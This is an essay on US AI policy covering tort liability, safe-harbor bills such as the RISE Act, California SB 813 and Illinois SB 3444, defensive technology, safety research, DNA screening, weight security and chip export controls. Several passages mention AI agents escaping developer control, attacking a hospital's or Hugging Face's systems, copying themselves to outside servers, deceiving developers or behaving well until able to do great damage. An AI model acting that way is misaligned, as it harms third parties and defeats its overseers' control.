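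Under product liability law, if a chatbot encouraged a depressed teenager to self-harm, a court might find that its design was defective or that its maker should have warned parents. In his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball points out that an influential 1998 guide for American judges has them weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. He explains that this makes liability for bad designs more like negligence than strict liability.

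A safe harbor protects a company from some lawsuits if the company meets stated conditions. For example, a law might protect the developer of a medical AI system from lawsuits over wrong diagnoses if the developer had told doctors how often the system made mistakes.

### Why liability looks like common ground

Liability, like a disclosure rule, lets developers choose their own safety methods and release models without permission. They also don't have to persuade anyone that their models are safe. If a developer is right that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, promising to pay for one costs it almost nothing.

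Safety-first advocates like liability because it gives the people who know most about a model a financial reason to look for dangers, including ones legislators haven't thought of. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI certification bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), makes the general case that the threat of liability encourages people to act reasonably and that lawsuits let the injured recover their losses. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI", because developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Polluters who don't pay for the damage they cause present much the same problem, and Weil came to AI from climate law, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

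Some business leaders agree. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project included AI liability rules in its policy plan, as Lau and colleagues report.

Ordinary tort law already applies to AI companies. In California, AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was also at fault (DLA Piper, 2025).

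### When the harm is larger than the company

The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would be worthwhile for society because it would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million.

Now suppose the developer has only $10 billion to lose. If the catastrophe happened, the victims could take everything the company owned and still recover only a tenth of their losses. For the developer, the precaution removes a 0.5 percent chance of losing $10 billion, which is worth $50 million. The precaution costs $200 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

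The developer in this example expects to lose every lawsuit. If its victims had only an even chance of proving negligence, the precaution would be worth $25 million to it. Even a company that was certain to lose in court would have to be worth more than $40 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. The largest AI developers are worth more than that, but a worse catastrophe could cause more damage than they could pay for, and a developer might lose much of its value once the public learned what its model had done.

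### Weil's proposals

Weil has tried for several years to fix this weakness. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. In his web forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he faults current law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for rarely letting courts award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own losses). By February 2026, when he spoke at Harvard College (2026), his plan combined strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance, with more insurance required for models with more dangerous capabilities.

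Strict liability would deal with the problem of proof that victims face under negligence law. A victim has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and courts do not count declining to build the model as one. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, its developer might therefore escape liability for negligence.

Insurance would deal with the company's limited wealth. Suppose the law required the developer in the example to insure against the full $100 billion, and an insurer charged the loss it expected. The precaution would cut the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer would willingly spend $200 million on it.

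It might be impossible to buy that much insurance. With $20 billion of cover, the precaution would save the developer $100 million in premiums and $50 million in its own expected losses, which is still less than $200 million. The cover would have to exceed $30 billion. The insurer would also have to know whether the developer had taken the precaution and how much it reduced the risk. Insurers usually estimate this from past claims, and they have none for an AI catastrophe. If they charged careful and careless developers the same premium, taking the precaution would not make insurance cheaper.

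Innovation-first supporters might prefer mandatory insurance to regulators, since insurers compete for business and have no reason to refuse a customer who pays enough. But if no insurer would cover a model, the insurance requirement would effectively ban it. Some safety-first advocates would think that sensible, while an accelerationist would see it as a licensing system run by insurance companies.

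Punitive damages would make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Weil proposes that courts award them after near misses, which are harms that a company can afford to pay for but that reveal a risk of something much worse. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's computers for a day, for example, the court would make the developer pay for the hospital's losses and for the risk it had imposed on everyone else.

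In the example, the developer could not pay for $90 billion of the catastrophe, which amounts to $900 million in expected harm. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 20 percent chance of causing a near miss. A punitive award of $4.5 billion for each near miss would raise the developer's expected costs by the same $900 million. If the precaution halved both chances, it would save the developer $450 million in expected punitive damages and $50 million in expected losses from the catastrophe itself. This total of $500 million equals the saving to society, so the developer would buy the precaution.

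The method fails if near misses are rare. If the chance of a near miss were 5 percent, the award would have to be $18 billion, which is more than the developer has. Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only when they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give courts no near miss to punish.

A developer could also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger, which in the example would save it up to $900 million in punitive damages. Weil accepts this possibility in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would base the size of an award largely on how far reducing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would then have to estimate that connection, as well as the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.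 Punitive damages would therefore require a jury to consider how likely a catastrophe is, a dispute that liability seemed to avoid.

Another problem is that one company's advances may lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, as Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He thinks making the first company pay for the resulting harm would be neither fair nor practical.

### Objections from Ball and others

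Ball is skeptical of the whole liability system. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he asks why judges and juries so often find safety problems in products that expert regulators consider safe. He blames a form of tort law that a few jurists and scholars devised in the mid-20th century, mostly without a legislative vote. Replying to readers there, he says courts are poorly suited to technical decisions and liability should not be used to force radical change on companies.

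A court that finds a model's design defective in effect sets a design rule, which the developer learns only after breaking it. This is a serious objection to one of liability's main attractions. Some innovation-first supporters might prefer a modest regulation they can read in advance.

Ball also argues that innovation does best where the law limits liability, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches and cell phone towers. But the vaccines also needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration, and SpaceX needs a federal license to launch. Ball rejects that kind of government control for AI models.

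One reader of Hyperdimensional replied that most of Ball's arguments concern a developer and its customers, who can agree in a contract on who pays for what, while a bystander has signed no contract. The reply is most convincing about catastrophes, because most victims of a pandemic or an attack on the power grid would never have dealt with the developer. Ball's argument is stronger for a business that buys accounting software and can negotiate the terms.

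Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, defends negligence against scholars who want to replace it, arguing that it suits general-purpose models better because it takes more account of their benefits to people other than their developers. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits, including $600 million for its developer, and cause $1 billion in expected harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $400 million and would not release the model, so society would lose $4 billion in net benefits. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and would release it.

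The same example can favor strict liability if the total benefits are only $800 million. Under negligence, the developer would still release the model, although the harm would exceed the benefits by $200 million. So the choice between the two rules depends partly on whether the benefits of AI that developers aren't paid for are larger than the harms they don't pay for, which the two sides dispute.

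Ramakrishnan and two co-authors have also argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until government regulates frontier AI properly, while Weil thinks tort law should be the centerpiece of AI governance.

Another law scholar, Kevin Frazier, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, arguing that liability rules that vary by state would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because the norms of AI are still forming. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) rejects the moratorium. Frazier's point about norms is a stronger objection to negligence, which requires a court to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, than to strict liability, which does not.

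### The safe harbors on offer

Since 2025, legislators have offered developers several kinds of protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, certification or audits.

| Proposal | What the developer does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal, 2025) | Publishes details of its product and tells professional users about its limits | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the product |
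| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Has an approved private body certify its model | A complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 version | Has its model certified in the same way | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut |
| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | Chooses to undergo an audit to a recognized standard | Evidence for a court to consider |
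| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publishes a safety protocol and a report on its model, and follows the protocol before release | Immunity for catastrophic harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly |

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Suppose a doctor uses an AI system to read a scan and it misses a tumor. Under the bill, the patient could sue the doctor, but the developer would be immune if it had met certain conditions and had not been reckless. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from her office, argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their products responsibly.

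In return, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would require the developer to publish a "model specification", which includes the hidden instructions that a product receives, any document of principles used to train it, and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. Ball and Kokotajlo asked for similar disclosures in 2024, but SB 53 left them out.

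This looks like a promising bargain. Safety-first advocates would get a valuable disclosure and give up little of what they care about most, because the bargain would cover professionals serving clients and not a terrorist building a weapon. Doctors and lawyers have more reason to object, because they might have to pay for AI mistakes they could not easily detect. A patient harmed by such a mistake might recover nothing if the doctor had been careful.

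The bill also gives developers 30 days to update their documents after discovering a serious new fault. A patient injured by the fault on the tenth day could sue the developer only if it had been reckless.

### Product liability in Congress

Two other proposals would make developers easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems under federal law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar terms in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, her plan for a national AI law. Republicans are therefore split on liability, with Lummis on one side and Hawley and Blackburn on the other.

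According to the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Blackburn's plan would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private citizens sue over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about a product, and products that are unreasonably dangerous. It would also require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, a duty the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The plan would override state laws on catastrophic risk, but victims could still sue under ordinary state tort law.

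Developers would therefore get a single national rule on catastrophic risk but could face lawsuits from several parties. According to the same article, this could be especially hard on small developers, who may be unable to afford to defend several cases at once. Tech industry advocates opposed the plan as too much regulation, and progressive groups opposed it for overriding state consumer protections.

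### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

California state senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote SB 813, and the verification nonprofit Fathom sponsored it. Under the first version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers could have used the certificate as a complete defense in injury lawsuits. *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, praised the bill as a predictable alternative to heavy regulation. It also warned lawmakers against deciding too early which rules should exist and who should certify companies.

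In a harsher analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity removes a company's reason to take care and makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause. It also noted that the certifying bodies would audit their own independence and that Fathom hoped to become one of them. The California Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent victims, both opposed the bill.

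By May 2025 the complete defense had become a presumption of reasonable care, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows. The presumption may have protected developers less than the term suggests, because a victim suing for negligence must already prove that the developer was careless. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped the presumption too.

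Support for the bill changed as legislators removed the protection. By July 2026 AI safety groups supported it and tech trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce now complained that a proposed seven-member commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. Legislators also removed the commission, and the Senate gave the bill final approval, 37 to 0.

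SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, offers no immunity. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Hiring an auditor is voluntary, and missing a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. The bill originally offered legal protection in exchange for certification, but before it passed, legislators removed most of what each side would have given up.

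### OpenAI's shield bill in Illinois

Developers sought protection from liability in a state legislature in 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February. Until then, OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that would have made it liable. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that experts told Wired the bill went further than anything OpenAI had supported before.

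The bill would have protected developers from liability when a frontier model helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It covered harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some crimes that an AI system committed without meaningful human involvement. OpenAI said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

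Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's liability for a highly dangerous activity does not usually depend on whether it meant to cause harm, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

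The conditions for protection were also easy to meet. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had already signed the European code and agreed to work with CAISI, so it probably would have needed to do little more. Anthropic had also signed the code, so the bill would probably have protected it too, but it opposed the bill. That makes its opposition more convincing than if the bill had helped only its rivals, though Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its reputation for caution.

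The bill stalled in May, when the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires yearly compliance audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call its audit requirement the first in any state (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, agreeing that outsiders should check their compliance, but they did not agree on who should pay for a catastrophe.

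### Misuse and open models

The Illinois shield would have covered a case in which a criminal uses a model to build a weapon, and the two approaches disagree sharply about who should be liable for the harm. Innovation-first supporters would blame the criminal and say that a developer can't be responsible for what every user does. Safety-first advocates would reply that the developer could have foreseen the misuse and made it harder, and that the criminal could never compensate thousands of victims.

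Ordinary negligence law can accommodate some of both arguments because a court can consider whether a particular safeguard was reasonable. Under strict liability, a developer could have to pay even after taking every known precaution, while a shield like the one in SB 3444 would protect it from paying even if it had carelessly left out an inexpensive safeguard.

Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would move some of the responsibility to businesses that deploy AI products. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially changed the product, or if it caused harm by deliberately misusing the product contrary to the developer's express warranty. This should reassure a developer whose business customer removes its safeguards, but it would help victims less if the person who removed them was anonymous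 or had no money.

The problem is hardest with open-weight models, because their developers can't watch how people use them or withdraw them after discovering a danger. Developers also earn nothing from most downloads, yet strict liability would make them liable for harm from any of them. That would revive the fear from the SB 1047 debate that companies would stop releasing open models.

Exempting open models would create the opposite problem. SB 3444 would have required a developer to describe its monitoring for catastrophic harm only to the extent that it deployed the model itself. A company that released a model for others to run could therefore have promised less monitoring and received the same immunity. The people most worried about misuse would consider this backwards, because a developer's safeguards are easiest to remove from an open model.

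### Does a safe harbor reward care or paperwork?

A safe harbor can make a developer more careful only if its conditions require care. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could pay the full $100 billion. Without a safe harbor, it would buy the $200 million precaution because that would cut its expected liability by $500 million. If a new law gave it immunity for publishing documents that cost $5 million to prepare, it would publish them and skip the precaution, unless it feared for its reputation. The chance of catastrophe would then be 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and the victims could no longer collect anything.

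Legislators could instead grant immunity only to developers that take the precaution. The rich developer would accept, since the precaution was already worth buying. But the developer with $10 billion would refuse, because the precaution costs $200 million and its expected liability for the catastrophe is only 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million. So the companies that most need an extra reason to be careful may be the least interested in a demanding safe harbor. Compulsory insurance would make the safe harbor more attractive to them, which is one reason to consider the two policies together.

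The RISE Act's published disclosures would still help doctors decide when to trust a product, and outsiders could use them to study how companies train their models. SB 3444 asked for much less, only a high-level summary of the developer's safety procedures, and the company could redact proprietary information. The bill also required the developer to follow its protocol before release, but the immunity clause did not require it to do so afterwards.

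Under SB 813's final wording, an audit helps a developer in court only if it persuades a judge or jury that the developer was careful, so a superficial audit should help little. But developers can't know in advance how much weight a court will give an audit, and predictability was a major benefit of the original safe harbor.

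## Security, defensive technology and safety research

Some policies aim to make society harder to hurt by funding better vaccines, safer software or research on how AI models work. They try to prevent harm that lawsuits can only compensate for afterward, such as when hackers shut down a hospital's computers and its emergency room has to close. Accelerationists can support much of this work because it adds technology and restricts hardly anyone, and safety-first advocates can support it because it limits the damage that a dangerous model could do.

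### Choosing which technology comes first

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named the underlying idea differential technological development. He argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial value, because someone somewhere will build it, but that people can influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

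Accelerationists would support speeding up vaccines but resist slowing any technology. They might be surprised that Bostrom wanted superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) early, even though he listed a badly programmed one among the ways humanity could go extinct. He thought it could help people deal with other dangers he feared more, such as tiny machines that copy themselves. People can therefore accept the principle and still disagree about whether to speed up AI.

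The main objection is that many technologies are hard to classify as either dangerous or protective. Software that finds a security flaw helps the owner repair it and a thief exploit it. Bostrom called developments that advance attack and defense equally "neutral" for security, except in the hands of responsible countries, which could use them to get ahead of their enemies. He also warned that defense might not keep up. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed half of even the vaccinated animals.

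### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into a political program in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. The sequel, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), spells out the program's name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants faster progress on defenses against disease, hacking, physical attack and misinformation. He also wants these defenses to avoid giving more power to a central authority, since that authority may itself be the source of the danger.

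He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. In his story, air filters in buildings have already slowed the virus. The epidemic then shrinks without a lockdown order if 60 percent of people put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive.

The story also shows d/acc's main weakness, which is that somebody has to install those filters beforehand. School districts may be as slow to adopt better ventilation as factories were to adopt electricity. AI safety critics made a stronger version of this objection, which Buterin calls the most compelling argument against his first essay. They argued that if AI matches human abilities in three years and far exceeds them three years later, there won't be time to build the defenses, so governments must also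 slow down the dangerous work.

Buterin replies that liability could get people to adopt defenses faster. He suggests, among other things, making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Every company with a large network would then have a strong reason to secure it. But the rule would be harsh on a company like Hugging Face, which might have owed damages to third parties if OpenAI's agents had used its servers to do something much worse. If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, which few accelerationists would support.

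Some investors like the idea of defensive acceleration. The career advice group 80,000 Hours reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a program inspired by it. Matt Clifford, the incubator's cofounder, had helped lead the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. Investors will fund a defense that customers want to buy, but they have less reason to fund sewage monitoring that warns a whole city of an epidemic, because residents benefit whether or not they pay. Such defenses usually need public or charitable money.

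### Public money for safety research

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is mostly about building AI faster and using it more widely, but it also recommends a research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program would study interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness (keeping it reliable when someone tries to trick it).

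The plan gives a practical reason for this. Nobody fully understands how frontier models work, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defense or anywhere else that lives are at stake. Safety-first advocates want much the same research because it might reveal whether a model is deceiving its developers. Neither side has to accept the other's reason, and the research restricts no company, so this is one of the easiest areas of AI policy to agree on.

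Agreeing to pay for this research is harder. The Action Plan recommends the program but sets no budget for it. Applications of AI have attracted money more easily. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department initiative that applies AI to scientific research. That is 500 times CAISI's yearly budget. Some of the initiative's 278 projects concern medicine and the reliability of the power grid, so they may also produce defenses, but they don't replace research into how the models themselves work.

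### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some critics on the safety-first side worry that safety research makes AI more capable. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want. It then helped OpenAI turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT, whose success drew other companies into a race.

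Defenders of the research reply that the order of arrival matters more than the speed. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and a reliable way to control it is twelve years away. If a research program brings the control method forward by four years and the dangerous AI by one, the control method arrives a year before the dangerous AI instead of two years after it. If the program brings both forward by two years, the gap stays at two years, which Bostrom would call neutral. But legislators and the people installing air filters would have two years less to prepare, so anyone who relies on them would be worse off.

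The reply is sound for research that helps safety much more than capability. Funders can't measure that balance in advance, but they can make sensible guesses. A test that detects whether a model is lying probably adds little capability, while a method that makes a model better at following long instructions probably adds a lot. Some gain in capability may also be worth tolerating, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their products.

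When safety research also makes AI more capable, an accelerationist would count that as a benefit. This side effect therefore makes it easier to win innovation-first support for the research, and reduces support mainly among people who want AI development to slow down.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone might learn from an AI model how to make a dangerous virus, but they would still need the DNA. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. These companies can check who the customer is and compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins before shipping it.

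Innovation-first supporters can accept screening because it puts no duty on AI developers and targets a specific harmful use, as Newsom wanted when he vetoed SB 1047. Safety-first advocates like it because it still works when someone has removed the safeguards from an open model. Screening also need not cost much. An industry that received a million orders a year and gave 1 percent of them an hour of human review would need about five full-time reviewers.

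The Biden and Trump administrations have both supported screening. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The Action Plan that July called for the government to enforce screening rather than take suppliers' word for it, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

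Attaching the screening rule to federal money is politically easy because researchers who dislike it can decline the grant. But terrorists are unlikely to have federal grants, so the rule wouldn't bind them directly. If nine out of ten suppliers screened their orders, an attacker would look for the tenth, so a rule that covers most of the market might stop a much smaller share of attackers. Closing that gap would take a law that binds every supplier, and some way to deal with suppliers abroad. AI may also help someone redesign a toxin so that its genes no longer resemble anything on the list, so suppliers have to keep improving their screening software. Supporters of light regulation might accept a short, fixed list more readily than a duty that grows as the technology advances.

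### Protecting model weights from theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the weights back. AI companies want to protect their property, people who worry about China want to preserve an American lead, and safety-first advocates want to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

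One simple method is to limit how much data can leave a developer's servers. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need nearly 42 days to copy the model, which gives security staff time to notice. The same limit would slow a model that tried to copy itself to outside servers. After OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026, companies had another reason to watch for threats from inside their networks as well as from outside.

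The law requires little security of AI developers so far. SB 53 lets developers decide how much protection is enough. Its incident-reporting rule covers a theft only if someone is killed or injured, so a company might not have to tell California that a foreign spy had copied its best model. The Action Plan recommends that federal agencies help, rather than require, American developers to guard against hackers and disloyal employees. In July 2026 the House passed a defense bill that would have the Pentagon assess espionage risks to military AI data centers.

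Rival developers could warn each other about attacks, but they may worry that antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, forbids it. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill that would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Its House sponsors include Obernolte and Trahan.

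The agreement does not extend to open models, whose developers publish the weights. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous for a thief to have will struggle to accept its developer publishing it. Tight security can also make it harder for outsiders to see what a company is doing, which should worry people like Kokotajlo who fear secret progress.

### AI-assisted cyber defense

Hugging Face contained the attack by OpenAI's agents using GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. On July 27, 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promised to build and share open security tools. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia cited the Hugging Face case as evidence that defenders need open models.

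One case where an open model was useful doesn't show that a closed one would have failed. Several of the alliance's members also had a commercial interest in the argument. Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir signed a letter that month, along with Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, urging the Trump administration to preserve access to open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei said the company opposed a categorical ban on open models but wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

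The government has its own program, Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on July 14. The Treasury Department leads it, with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. It is a clearinghouse through which federal agencies, AI companies and the owners of critical infrastructure can fix software flaws that advanced AI models discover. Trump's June executive order on frontier AI required it.

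A made-up example shows why this kind of coordination matters. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers would have found 20 of them without AI. Then everyone gets an AI tool on the same day that finds all 1,000. Defenders are better off only if they repair more than 980 flaws before attackers can use them. If they repair 900, attackers can use the other 100, five times as many as they would have found without the tool. A large software company might repair 98 percent in time, but a small-town water utility probably wouldn't.

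Defenders would do much better if they had the tool a few months before anyone else. But a head start means keeping the tool from everyone who isn't on a list of approved users, which is hard to reconcile with the alliance's promise of open tools. Safety-first advocates would usually accept the delay. Supporters of open models would ask who chooses the list, and small companies would have good reason to fear being left off it.

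Legislators have also proposed help for slow defenders. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals for government and business to deploy defensive AI together, and for training local governments and the private operators of essential services. Other bills, including one by Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Buterin suggested putting that liability on the owner of the hacked machine instead.

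### The dispute over chip exports

Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, so a government that controls chip sales can influence who builds one. The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years. These hardware controls are separate from the ones the Commerce Department briefly placed on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Export controls fit Bostrom's exception for responsible countries, since they are meant to keep a technology with both peaceful and military uses in the hands of friendly countries.

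Export controls on chips also divide the innovation-first camp. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began judging applications case by case, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say in such sales. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, compared chips to weapons. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and shared a post saying that it would handicap the president, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). When the activist Laura Loomer also attacked the bill, Mast dismissed her argument as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points", as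 Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports.

Opponents of tighter controls say that customers who can't buy American chips will help a competitor grow. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman makes this case by recalling his 1998 vote to regulate commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He sees the same thing happening with chips, because the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

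The satellite case is a valid warning. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence because they count chips without showing how powerful they are, and China might have built up its own chip industry whatever Washington did. Current sales to China also pay for little of Nvidia's research. The company said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centers was close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but that none had shipped. Nvidia may still want to sell to China in the future.

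### The chip bills in December 2026

Supporters of tighter controls added three bills to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The table shows what each bill would do.

| Bill | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad | The technology is unproven |
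| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China, and stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers | The president loses flexibility |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then apply American controls to their companies | Allied companies lose sales |

The Chip Security Act has the broadest support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor. Supporters quoted by the committee point out that Trump's own Action Plan recommended checking where chips are. One way is to time a chip's response to a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round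 trip, is at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in Shanghai.

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that such mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on November 30, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. That makes the warning less persuasive, although software that works for a cooperative customer may not stop a determined smuggler.

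The AI OVERWATCH Act changed as it moved through Congress. The committee's version in January would have let Congress block a license. The version in the Senate defense bill extends Trump's existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and requires the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that sales of lesser chips meet certain conditions, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lau and colleagues describe a November revision with a permanent ban, while Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports in December that the ban would last at least 18 months. Since Trump has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips, the bill would mostly stop him or a later president from changing course.

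Congress came close to acting in October 2025, when the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese customers could. Nvidia and the White House then got it removed from that year's defense bill. The company had much less influence in November 2026, after news reports linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing called the allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Both committee votes came before the scandal, so it did not create the support for the bills, but it probably made them harder to remove.

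On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the three bills to the final defense package, Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks. Negotiators had changed the bills little, though they softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. As of December 4 Congress had not released or passed the final package, though it has passed a defense authorization bill every year for half a century.

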